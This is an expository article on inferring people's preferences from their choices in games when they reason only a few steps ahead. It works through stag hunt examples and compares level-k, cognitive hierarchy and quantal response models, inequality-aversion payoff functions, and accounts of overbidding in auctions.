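# Inferring human values from strategic behaviour when people reason only a few steps ahead

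## Why a choice in a game does not show what a person wants

Inferring values from strategic behaviour means trying to work out how much people care about different outcomes from how they act towards one another, for instance from their bids in an auction or their offers in a negotiation. These acts depend both on what a person wants and on what that person expects others to do, so people with quite different wants can act the same way. Experimental economists face this problem when they try to tell whether laboratory subjects who share money do so out of generosity or calculation. Designers of machines that learn human preferences face it too, and *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui, Hartline and Wright, 2022) names artificial intelligence alongside economics as a field with a growing use for models of preferences.

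### Games, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which each player's outcome depends on the choices of all the players (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). A game consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. A payoff is how much a player values an outcome, which can differ from the money the player receives, since people may dislike risk or care about what others get. A player's belief assigns probabilities to the others' possible actions, and a best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief.

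A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one per player, in which every action is a best response to the rest. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, recommend thinking of it as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which players choose rationally and have correct beliefs about each other's choices. If those beliefs are correct, an analyst can measure what players expected by counting what their opponents did. This assumption is reasonable for people who have played the same game many times, but much less reasonable for initial play, when the game is new to them. Crawford and colleagues review experiments in which first-time players depart from equilibrium systematically. Most of these players seem to start from an instinctive guess about the others and reason one to three steps from it, as level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe.

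### Watching one person choose

When a person decides alone, we can infer what they want fairly directly from what they choose. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference (1938), a researcher observes one consumer buying goods at varying prices and incomes. If the consumer could have afforded a different basket but did not buy it, the researcher concludes that the consumer likes the chosen basket at least as much. Both the researcher and the consumer know what the consumer will get from each choice.

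Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that a choice no longer clearly shows what a person wants when the person does not know the outcome. The researcher then has to infer from each choice both how much the person values the outcomes and how likely the person thinks they are. Manski's example is schooling. Suppose that young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account. The researcher may wrongly conclude from their enrolment decisions that they do not care about the earnings.

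In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove this uncertainty by offering lotteries and announcing the odds. In a game, the experimenter cannot announce the odds of what a human opponent will do while that opponent is still deciding. Castillo, Cross and Freer describe the problem in terms of choice sets. Revealed preference analysis requires the researcher to know what the person could have had, which in a game depends on what other people do. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, takes the failure in games as a particularly vivid reason to abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. Manski concludes more mildly that choices remain useful evidence, but that the researcher also needs data on expectations.

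### A stag hunt

A small game shows how bad the problem can be. Rousseau describes hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, and says any of them would run off after a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns this story into a two-player game with the following payoffs, which can be read as dollars.

| | The other chooses Stag | The other chooses Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Stag** | 4 each | player 0, other 3 |
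| **Player chooses Hare** | player 3, other 0 | 3 each |

Suppose a player cares only about her own money and expects the other player to choose Stag with probability p. Hare pays her 3 dollars for certain and Stag pays 4p dollars on average, so Stag is her best response when p is above 3/4. Both players choosing Stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare. Skyrms observes that someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either will hunt hare, and that players need some trust in each other to reach the better equilibrium. Choosing Hare therefore does not show that a player prefers 3 dollars to 4.

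Now let the player care about the other person too. Her payoff is her own money plus α times the other's money: α = 0 makes her selfish, α = 1 means that she values a dollar for the other as much as a dollar for herself, and a negative α means spite. Her expected payoffs are

Stag: p(4 + 4α) + (1 − p)(0 + 3α)

Hare: p(3 + 0) + (1 − p)(3 + 3α)

The term 3α(1 − p) appears in both lines, because a partner who hunts hare gets 3 whatever she does. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

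expected advantage of Stag = 4p(1 + α) − 3.

Concern for the other matters only when the partner has chosen Stag. Her own choice then decides whether the partner gets 4 or nothing.

People also make mistakes, and the usual way to represent them is the logit rule. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ, the precision, measures how strongly choices react to payoff differences. At λ = 0 the player picks at random; as λ grows, she comes ever closer to always choosing the best response. With two actions the rule has a simple form. The log-odds of Stag, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of Stag divided by the probability of Hare, equal λ times the advantage of Stag:

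log-odds of Stag = λ[4p(1 + α) − 3].

Suppose that 73% of a large group of similar players choose Stag. The odds are 73 to 27, and their logarithm is very close to 1. If λ = 1, the bracket must equal 1, which means that p(1 + α) = 1. Selfish players who are sure their partners will choose Stag fit this equation (p = 1, α = 0). So do mildly generous players who are fairly confident of it (p = 0.8, α = 0.25), and players who care about the other as much as themselves and think their partners are as likely to choose Stag as not (p = 0.5, α = 1). In all three cases, the expected advantage of Stag is worth one dollar, and the predicted share of players choosing it is 73%.

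The data do not establish that λ is 1, though, and a different value changes all of these answers. The table gives the α that reproduces the 73% for several combinations of belief and precision.

| Belief p that the other chooses Stag | α if λ = 0.5 | α if λ = 1 | α if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.75 |

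The same observation fits both people who are slightly spiteful and people who value a stranger's dollar more than their own. A larger sample would not help, because it would only measure the 73% more precisely, and that still gives one equation with three unknowns. The 73% does rule out some combinations. For example, the players cannot be selfish if λ = 0.5, because p would have to exceed 1. But this bound also changes with λ, so it helps little if we don't know how noisy the players are.

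The differences start to matter when somebody wants to predict behaviour under new conditions, which Chui and colleagues describe as the main use of estimated preferences. Keep λ = 1 and let the players learn for certain that their partners will choose Stag. The selfish players were already sure of that, and 73% of them go on choosing it. Among the mildly generous the share rises to 88%, and among those with α = 1 to 99%. An organiser deciding whether to pay for a system of binding promises would get three different forecasts from the same data. (An experimenter can also turn such differences to use, by changing what players expect while leaving their payoffs alone.)

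### The same puzzle in real experiments

The figure of 73% is invented but realistic. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compares two experimental stag hunts in which 64% and 81% of players chose Stag in the first round. In both games, a selfish player switches from Hare to Stag at a belief of about 0.54, and that player's expected gain grows at the same rate as p moves away from this value. Selfish players with the same beliefs and the same λ should therefore have chosen Stag equally often in both.

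The games differed in how much more coordinating on Stag was worth than coordinating on Hare, and this gap was larger in the game with the 81%. Silva's explanation is that players weigh the size of the better payoff against the risk that their partner chooses Hare. The logit formula allows at least two accounts of how they do this. Perhaps the larger payoff made players more confident that their partners would choose Stag, which is a change in p. Or perhaps players cared about their partners, who also benefited more from a choice of Stag in that game, in which case α was above zero all along. We cannot tell from the first-round shares which account is right.

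Errors are not the source of the trouble, either. Manski gives an example in which everybody optimises perfectly. In the ultimatum game a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. Manski considers proposers with two kinds of taste. Some want only their own money, while others maximise the product of the two players' earnings, a strong form of fairness. Each kind may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer:

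- from 1/2 at an offer of nothing to certainty at an even split;
- from zero to certainty at an even split;
- from zero to certainty only when the responder gets everything.

With 12 dollars to divide, the selfish proposers offer 3, 6 and 6 dollars under these beliefs, and the fair-minded ones offer 6, 6 and 8. Two selfish types and two fair-minded types therefore propose an even split, so a proposer who offers half may be afraid of a refusal rather than fair-minded.

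### Payoffs, depth of reasoning and noise

Recovering values from choices in games thus requires separating three unknowns: the players' payoffs, their depth of reasoning and the noise in their choices. In the stag hunt these correspond to α, p and λ. Depth of reasoning takes the place of p because the number of steps a player thinks ahead is one account of where her beliefs come from. A player who supposes that the other picks at random holds p = 0.5. A player who thinks one step further works out what such a person would do. If she takes that person to be selfish, with λ = 1, the formula gives log-odds of −1, and she expects Stag with probability 0.27. If she takes the person to have α = 1, she expects it with probability 0.73. Her decision therefore depends on both her own payoffs and the payoffs she attributes to the other player.

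An account of this kind is necessary because rationality alone restricts beliefs very little. Crawford and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Heads is a best response for the second player if she expects the first to play Tails. Tails is a best response for him if he expects her to play Tails, and so on without end. A chain of beliefs like this can justify any choice, even if both players are rational and know that they are.

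The traditional shortcut is to assume that players' beliefs are correct. In the stag hunt, this means setting p to the observed 0.73, which gives a single answer of α = 0.37 at λ = 1. If the players were selfish but too sure of their partners, the analyst would wrongly conclude that they cared about others. Manski argues that people forming expectations face the same difficulties as the economists who study them, since both have limited data and no guarantee that their assumptions are right. He considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people generally arrive at the truth. Experiments on initial play support this doubt.

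Choices also contain a good deal of noise. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2021), Alempaki, Colman and colleagues tried to make best responding as easy as they could. Their subjects played eight games with three actions per player. Before choosing in each game, subjects ranked the possible pairs of earnings from most to least liked and estimated how many of ten potential opponents would take each action. Both answers stayed on screen while they chose. Even so, only 54% of choices were best responses to the subject's stated beliefs when the researchers counted only the subject's own money. The figure rose to 57% when they used the rankings, which allow for concern about the other player. Picking at random among three actions would produce about 33%.

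The measurements may explain part of the shortfall, since a ranking does not show how much a person prefers one outcome to another, and a stated belief may differ from the one a person acts on. But people are also inconsistent in much simpler settings. An earlier version of the same paper, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), cites experiments in which people chose several times between the same two lotteries with known odds, and most of them switched at least once. In the games, however, subjects made a poor choice less often when it lost them more expected payoff. The logit rule has the same property, although λ has to be estimated from the data.

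## Choosing a model of how people reason about each other

In the stag hunt, we couldn't infer a player's values from her choice because her belief p could be almost anything. A model of reasoning narrows down p by computing it from the game. Economists have several such models for first encounters. They differ in what players believe about one another and in where mistakes enter, so the same choice can imply different beliefs, and therefore different payoffs, depending on the model.

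### Guess two thirds of the average

Steps of reasoning are easiest to see in a guessing game. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a prize. A player with no idea what the others will do might expect an average of 50 and guess 33. A player who expects the others to reason like this should guess 22, and one more step leads to 15. The sequence only comes to rest at zero, and everybody guessing zero is the game's only Nash equilibrium. (These figures ignore the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is small in a large group.)

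Crawford and colleagues point out that the argument for zero is stronger than the argument for most equilibria because it does not require players to know each other's beliefs. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and the same reasoning repeats down to zero. Players only have to be rational, believe that the others are rational, believe that the others believe this too, and so on without end.

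Rosemarie Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game with targets of 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3 of the average. None of her subjects made the equilibrium guess in the first round, according to Crawford and colleagues' review. Guesses bunched near 50 multiplied by the target once, twice or three times, and the bunches moved when the target changed. More than 7,500 newspaper readers later played essentially the same game with a target of 2/3. They had far more time to think and could consult other people, but few chose the equilibrium.

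These results show that people stop after a few steps, but they don't show what the steps are. Someone who guesses 22 may have started from 50 and multiplied by two thirds twice. Or she may have ruled out every guess above 67, treated the remaining numbers as equally likely, and taken two thirds of their average of 33. With only one guess from each person, an analyst cannot tell which method she used.

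### The models

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) defines the main models side by side. To keep the formulas short, suppose both players have the same actions and payoffs, as in the stag hunt. Let R(q, λ) be the choice probabilities under the logit rule for a player who has precision λ and expects the opponent to choose with probabilities q.

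In the level-k model, a level-0 player follows a fixed non-strategic rule, usually picking every action with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If P_k stands for the choice probabilities at level k, then

P_k = best response to P_(k−1).

Analysts add errors to these best responses, but the players assume that those one level below make none. Stahl and Wilson (1994) proposed a version in which players allow for others' errors. In its simplest form, all players share one known precision, λ, and P_k = R(P_(k−1), λ). With λ = 1 and a uniform level-0, selfish stag hunters then choose Stag 27% of the time at level 1 and 13% at level 2.

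Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) gave players a broader view of the population in their cognitive hierarchy model. A level-2 player knows that some people are at level 0 and others at level 1, and in what proportion. The shares f(j) of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter τ is the average level:

f(j) = e^(−τ) τ^j / j!

A level-k player best responds to the average behaviour of all lower levels:

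Q_(k−1) = [f(0)P_0 + … + f(k−1)P_(k−1)] / [f(0) + … + f(k−1)].

Camerer and colleagues suggested τ = 1.5. At that value, a level-2 player in the guessing game thinks that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% guess 33. She expects an average of 40 and guesses 27, whereas a level-2 player in the level-k model would guess 22. Nobody above level 0 makes errors in the cognitive hierarchy model, so the random choices of level-0 players must account for all the noise in the data.

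Quantal cognitive hierarchy keeps these beliefs and replaces the best response with the logit rule:

P_k = R(Q_(k−1), λ).

With Poisson-distributed levels, the model has two parameters, τ and λ. At λ = 1 and τ = 1.12, a selfish level-2 stag hunter chooses Stag 18% of the time, rather than the 13% above, because she expects some players to be level-0 and choose Stag half the time.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, has no levels. All players choose noisily, and their beliefs match the noisy choices that the others actually make:

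P = R(P, λ).

A solution to this equation is a set of choice probabilities that players would produce if they expected those same probabilities from each other. For selfish stag hunters with λ = 1, the solution is 6% Stag. If players expected 13%, they would choose Stag 8% of the time. If they expected 8%, they would choose it still less often, and repeating this step leads to 6%. The earlier shortcut of setting p to the observed 73%, which gave α = 0.37, was an application of QRE. But the equation can have more than one solution. With α = 0.37 and λ = 1, a Stag share of about 7% also satisfies it. Wright and Leyton-Brown follow the usual practice of starting from random play at λ = 0 and tracing the solution as λ rises, which in this example leads to the 7% solution.

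Goeree and Holt (2004) proposed noisy introspection as a middle way. A player responds with precision λ to a belief about the opponent. She forms this belief by imagining the opponent's response to a further belief, at the lower precision λ/t, where t is greater than 1. Each further layer is noisier again:

P = R(B_1, λ), B_1 = R(B_2, λ/t), B_2 = R(B_3, λ/t²), and so on.

The analyst does not need to choose a level-0 rule, because the imagined choices far enough down the chain of reasoning are close to random whatever rule the chain starts from. All players reason in the same way, as in QRE, but their beliefs can be wrong. With λ = 1 and t = 2, selfish stag hunters choose Stag 17% of the time.

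### A series of answers for each level

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, dealt with the ambiguity in Nagel's data by having each subject play 16 different games. Each player has a range of permitted guesses and a personal target, and earns more the closer her guess comes to her target times the other player's guess. Subjects played with anonymous, randomly chosen partners and saw no results between games, so they had little chance to learn.

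In one such game, player A may guess from 300 to 500 and has a target of 0.7, while player B may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 1.5. A level-1 player A expects B to guess 500, the middle of B's range, and guesses 0.7 times that, or 350. A level-2 player A expects B to guess 600, which is 1.5 times the middle of A's range, and guesses 420. The other guesses are calculated in the same way.

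| | Player A guesses | Player B guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 350 | 600 |
| **Level 2** | 420 | 525 |
| **Level 3** | 367.5 | 630 |
| **Equilibrium** | 500 | 750 |

Each level produces its own series of guesses over 16 games with different ranges and targets. Of the 88 subjects in the main treatments, 43 matched one series to within half a unit in at least seven games: 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, 3 matched level 3 and 8 matched equilibrium. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 distinct guesses, so subjects are very unlikely to have done this by accident.

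This matters for inferring values because the predicted series assume that players care only about their own expected earnings. Crawford and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs, rather than altruism, spite or aversion to risk, explain why the 35 subjects at levels 1 to 3 departed from equilibrium. The evidence is weaker for the other 45 subjects. Statistical estimates put them at the same levels in roughly the same proportions, but about half of all departures from equilibrium in the experiment remain unexplained.

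The games also distinguished players who repeatedly best-respond from players who eliminate senseless guesses, and hardly any subjects seemed to be eliminating. The experimenters trained and paid 19 people to eliminate once and then respond to what was left. Seven of them passed a test that marked level-2 answers as wrong, but then guessed like level-2 players anyway. The games cannot distinguish level-k from the cognitive hierarchy. A player's best guess depends only on the median guess she expects from her partner, and with plausible shares of each level, that median comes from level 1. Hierarchy players at levels 2 and 3 therefore make the same guesses as a level-k player at level 2.

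### Predicting choices in new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models on a much wider set of games. They pooled ten experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and split the games at random into ten parts. They fitted each model to nine parts, measured the probability it gave to the choices in the tenth, and repeated this with different splits. Testing on new games is important because a flexible model can fit the noise in the games it was fitted to. The models' ranking on the fitted games agreed with their ranking on the new ones only 45% of the time.

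Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour poorly. In 82% of the games, at least one subject took an action that no equilibrium allows, so the researchers mixed some random choice into the equilibrium model. The best-fitting mixture was well over half random. Among the behavioural models, QRE and noisy introspection predicted better on some datasets, and level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy on others. Stahl and Wilson's model, which has both levels and logit errors, predicted better overall than all four. Wright and Leyton-Brown took this as a sign that limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors are separate phenomena, and that a good model needs both.

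They then varied the details of Stahl and Wilson's model and recommended a version called Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, which predicted new games better with two parameters than the original did with five. In this version, people have beliefs about players at all lower levels of reasoning. It made the held-out choices about 4,000 times as probable as an otherwise identical two-parameter model in which people consider only the next level down. That factor covers more than a thousand choices, so the average gain is less than 1% per choice. Such a small gain, spread over many games, supports using the model as a default for prediction but does not establish how any particular person thinks.

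The best parameter values are also less settled than the popularity of τ = 1.5 suggests. Camerer and colleagues offered that value as a reasonable guess, and *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses it to calculate benchmark predictions. In their detailed analysis of the pooled data, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate τ for the original hierarchy model at between 0.70 and 0.76 (the paper's introduction gives an even lower range). For the version with logit errors, they suggest τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20, with payoffs in cents. The units matter because multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the predictions unless λ is adjusted to match.

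### Where the reasoning starts

In all the models with levels, the analyst must decide what level-0 players do. This assumption matters more than any other because every higher level responds to it, directly or through the levels in between. The uniform rule is only a convention. A level-0 player might instead always choose the action with the largest possible payoff, which is Stag in the stag hunt. The table shows how often selfish players with λ = 1 choose Stag under each assumption.

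| | Level-0 picks at random | Level-0 goes for the largest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 50% | 100% |
| **Level 1** | 27% | 73% |
| **Level 2, responding to level 1 only** | 13% | 48% |
| **Level 2, hierarchy with τ = 1.12** | 18% | 61% |

Selfish level-1 players choose Stag either 27% or 73% of the time, depending on the rule, and an analyst who picks the wrong rule will try to explain the difference by the players' payoffs.

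Crawford and colleagues accept the uniform rule for abstract games with neutral labels and adapt it elsewhere. In a game of hide-and-seek, for example, level-0 players may be drawn to the places that stand out. Such choices need a good understanding of the setting, so Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for a rule that an analyst can compute from the payoffs of any game. They tried every combination of six simple criteria. The best combination, which they call linear4, favours actions that meet any of these four:

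- the action can lead to the player's highest possible payoff;
- its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other action;
- it can lead to the smallest difference between the players' payoffs;
- in a symmetric game, it pays most if both players choose it.

Each criterion f gives an action a score f(a), which is zero if the action does not meet it. The level-0 probability of an action is proportional to

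w_0 + w_1f_1(a) + w_2f_2(a) + w_3f_3(a) + w_4f_4(a),

where the weights add up to 1 and w_0 stands for purely random choice. If a criterion recommends all actions equally, it drops out. In the stag hunt, the highest payoff and the symmetric payoff point to Stag, and the worst case points to Hare. Fairness drops out, since both players earn the same whenever they choose alike. The estimated weight on the highest payoff exceeds that on the worst case, so level-0 players lean towards Stag.

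These rules greatly improved predictions for level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy, with the largest gains for the two weaker models. Adding the remaining two criteria, regret and the players' total payoff, improved the fit to known games but worsened predictions for new ones. Of the four, fairness received by far the largest weight, although random choice still received nearly half of the total. This complicates inferring values, because the model can now explain a fair choice as an unreflective level-0 habit instead of a concern for others.

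The companion paper, *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018), is about what may count as a level-0 rule. It defines the level-k and hierarchy models for any level-0 behaviour, so a test for hidden strategic reasoning is needed. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a test is needed. An earlier neural network, GameNet, had learned its level-0 rule from data and predicted best when its designers treated everybody as level 0, as if people did not reason about each other at all. d'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's level-0 part could itself compute a noisy best response to what the opponent was likely to do. Their own network first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number, which prevents it from working out what the opponent wants and responding to it.

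On 366 games, the restricted network combined with a quantal cognitive hierarchy predicted play as well as GameNet. Without the higher levels, it did worse than a hierarchy built on random level-0 play, so the steps of reasoning help explain how people play. A level-0 rule that used only the player's own payoffs also predicted poorly, which suggests that even people who do not reason about others' choices consider others' payoffs.

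Researchers disagree about how many people play at level 0. Costa-Gomes and Crawford estimated that none do. Crawford and colleagues regard a low share as a good sign, since a model that puts most people at level 0 describes their choices without explaining them. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the share at 32% with the uniform rule, 37% with linear4, and 58% when they added payoff sizes to the criteria. In the fitted models of d'Eon and colleagues, it is more than 70%.

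Part of this gap comes from the games used. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment because its hundreds of possible guesses required too much computation, and 108 of their 142 games have just three actions. With so few actions, a careless level-1 player looks much like a random one. In their version of level-k, which has uniform errors, the level-0 share could lie anywhere between 1% and 42%. The rest of the gap depends partly on how level-0 is defined, because a richer level-0 rule covers people whom a uniform rule would have to count as imperfect strategists.

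Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) report that a few experimenters have tried to observe level-0 behaviour directly. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2010) made subjects in a guessing game choose under an unpredictable time limit and revise later. They took the early choices as level 0 and found them no different from random ones. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) let teammates send each other one message arguing for a guess, and inferred the players' starting points from the arguments. These starting points did differ from random choice. Players who reasoned further also assumed that others would start from much the same points as the level-0 players actually proposed, which the models require. The two methods may measure different things, since a choice made under time pressure may differ from what a thoughtful player imagines others will do.

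### Consistent beliefs or different levels

QRE avoids the dispute over level 0. It has one parameter, applies to any game, and assumes that players' beliefs about each other match the behaviour it predicts. It often fits first-time play better than Nash equilibrium with added noise, because it assumes players take account of each other's mistakes. It also lets an analyst infer beliefs from observed choices, as in the stag hunt shortcut.

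Crawford and colleagues argue that correct beliefs are even less plausible in first encounters under quantal response equilibrium (QRE) than under Nash equilibrium, because players would have to find a set of probabilities that reproduces itself, which is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Defenders can reply that QRE only has to describe behaviour, not how people think. But without either experience or the right reasoning, players would match its predictions only by luck, and in some experiments QRE departs from Nash equilibrium in the opposite direction from the subjects. Its predictions also depend heavily on the assumed distribution of errors, which raises the separate question of how far choices can refute it. Goeree and Holt themselves prefer to use QRE for behaviour after learning, and designed noisy introspection for first encounters.

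The best evidence for level models comes from differences between people. QRE gives everyone in the same position the same choice probabilities, which fits poorly with the separate clusters of guesses in Nagel's data and the individual series of guesses in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's. People can also take one or two steps from a simple guess the first time they meet a game. However, Crawford and Costa-Gomes helped to develop level models, and their review argues for them, though it also reports results that help the case for QRE. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) found no important difference in fit between QRE and the cognitive hierarchy in Stahl and Wilson's games. They also linked the two models through a generalised QRE in which players differ in precision and misjudge the precision of others, so differences between people need not be differences in how many steps they reason.

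Recent work has not settled the matter. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares models on games in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. In every treatment, a hierarchy with logit errors fitted better than one without them. It also fitted better than a version of QRE, but that difference was not statistically significant when subjects had to state their complete plans in advance. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) questions the structure of level models on theoretical grounds. In level-k, only the starting point is biased, and every later step is a correct inference. The paper's alternative leaves the starting point unrestricted and puts the bias in how players respond at each step.

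Quantal cognitive hierarchy is currently the most defensible default for first encounters, because it allows for shallow reasoning and for people making mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoff more. An analyst who uses it to infer payoffs should run it with more than one level-0 rule and be suspicious of any value that appears under only one of them.

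## Choosing what people may care about

To infer payoffs from choices, an analyst must first decide which payoffs are possible. In the examples so far, players could care only about their own money and, with weight α, the other player's money. Economists also use payoff functions that allow for caution about risk or dislike of inequality. Economists who study auctions and public-goods games disagree about which of these tastes people have, partly because they make different assumptions about players' beliefs and mistakes.

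### Four payoff functions

Let x be a player's own money and y the other player's. The simplest assumption is that only her own money counts:

payoff = x.

Someone with this payoff values a coin toss for 16 dollars or nothing as much as 8 dollars for certain.

To allow for risk aversion, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, use a curved function:

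payoff = x^(1 − r).

At r = 0 the payoff is just the money, and a higher r makes each additional dollar count for less. At r = 0.5 the payoff is the square root of the money, and the same coin toss is worth only 4 dollars.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed that people dislike inequality in both directions, and usually dislike it more when they are behind:

payoff = x − a × (amount by which she is behind) − b × (amount by which she is ahead).

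With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, getting 8 dollars while the other player gets 2 is worth 6.5. Getting 2 while the other gets 8 is worth −1, so this player would refuse that offer in the ultimatum game.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) put weights on the other's money that depend on who has more:

payoff = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when she is ahead, and (1 − σ)x + σy when she is behind.

With ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, the same two divisions are worth 5.6 and 2.6, and she accepts the 2 dollars. A further parameter lowers the weight on the other person's money if that person has behaved badly, so this model can also explain a refusal as punishment.

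For two players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula is the Charness–Rabin formula with ρ = b and σ = −a. They differ on whether people who are behind resent the other player's gains or still welcome them. The table applies all four functions to the stag hunt and shows how confident a player must be that her partner will choose Stag before she chooses it herself.

| Payoff function | Stag is the best response if p is above |
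|---|---|
| Money alone | 0.75 |
| Risk aversion, r = 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fehr–Schmidt, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Charness–Rabin, ρ = 0.4, σ = 0.1 | 0.55 |

The player who dislikes inequality behaves almost like the selfish one. She would feel bad about deserting her partner but would also resent being deserted, and the two feelings nearly cancel out. An analyst who sees only her choices in this game could easily miss both.

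### Why people bid too much in auctions

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. In the private-value version, each bidder knows what the object is worth to her because the experimenter tells her how much she will receive if she wins. Suppose there are two bidders, and every value v up to some maximum is equally likely. If a bidder's rival bids a fixed fraction of his value, her chance of winning is proportional to her bid b. If she cares only about expected money, she then maximises (v − b) × b and bids half her value. This is the equilibrium, but laboratory subjects usually bid more.

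Risk aversion can explain this, because a higher bid raises the chance of winning but reduces the profit. With r = 0.5, the bidder maximises √(v − b) × b and bids two thirds of her value. But a bidder with r = 0 makes the same bid if she thinks that her chance of winning rises with the square of her bid, perhaps because she imagines two rivals instead of one. She maximises (v − b) × b², which is the square of the first expression and so is highest at the same bid.

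Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, tested how far noise could account for overbidding. Their subjects bid in pairs, with possible values of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 in one treatment and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 in the other. The equilibrium bids are 0 to 5 in both treatments, but the costs of a mistake differ. For example, bidders with a value of 6 or 7 should both bid 3. With a value of 6, a bidder loses three times as much by bidding 4 as by bidding 2, and with a value of 7 the reverse is true. If bidders make costlier mistakes less often, overbidding should be more common in the treatment with the higher values, and it was.

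But subjects also overbid in the other treatment, so Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion to QRE. They estimated r at 0.52 (standard error 0.10), and the model closely matched the whole distribution of bids. A model in which people simply enjoy winning fitted significantly worse, while one in which they misjudge probabilities did about as well as risk aversion. The algebra above would suggest this, since treating a probability as its square has the same effect on bids as r = 0.5.

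Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, kept the assumption that bidders care only about money and changed the assumptions about their beliefs. They re-analysed the 400 bids from the first five rounds of this experiment, before subjects had much chance to learn. When they estimated a separate precision for each subject, they classified 65% as level-1 bidders who expect others to bid at random and 16% as equilibrium bidders. The level-k model fitted better than QRE under every assumption about noise that they tried. With one precision for everybody, the log-likelihood was −644 for level-k and −688 for QRE, so level-k gave each observed bid about 12% more probability on average.

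We can learn little about risk aversion from this comparison, because Crawford and Iriberri deliberately excluded it from both models. They therefore compared level-k with a weaker version of QRE than the one Goeree and colleagues had proposed. The two models also make almost the same predictions here. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids departs from equilibrium only when her value is 12, where she bids 6 instead of 5. Most of the gap in fit must come from how costly bidders think their mistakes are. Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, concludes that these data make a formal comparison of level-k and equilibrium almost impossible.

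A deeper problem for level-k is that it predicts the same bids as equilibrium when all values in a range are equally likely, as in most experiments, yet subjects overbid there too. Crawford and Iriberri accept this limit and claim to explain overbidding only for other distributions of values. In the model's favour, they found a similar share of these level-1 bidders, 59% to 65%, in two experiments on common-value auctions, where the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Winners of such auctions often overpay because they overlook that they probably made the most optimistic estimate. Level-k can thus connect two kinds of overbidding that economists usually explain separately, although the share of these bidders was only 21% in a third common-value experiment.

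Advocates of risk aversion can point to evidence from outside auctions. In the matching pennies study, one player chose between a safe action that paid 160 or 200 cents and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. Goeree and colleagues proved that if players care only about expected money, no version of QRE predicts the risky action less than half the time. Subjects chose it 35% of the time. Level-k with money payoffs doesn't explain this either. Against a random opponent, the risky action pays 190 cents on average and the safe one 180, so a level-1 player takes the risk, and a level-2 player does too. (Subjects played ten rounds, so this was not purely initial play.) The estimated r was 0.44 in the game, and the same subjects' choices between lotteries with known odds implied an r of 0.31.

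Other results make it less clear that r measures a stable taste. Goeree and colleagues also estimated r at 0.42 in Jack Ochs's (1995) matching pennies games, where subjects earned tickets for a prize draw instead of money. Ten tickets give ten times the chance of one, so someone who maximises expected payoff should be risk neutral about tickets, however cautious she is with money. Goeree and colleagues conclude that paying in tickets failed to remove risk aversion, but r may also reflect some other departure from the model. They also mention that risk aversion inferred from auction bids can run opposite to that inferred from the prices at which people will sell a lottery.

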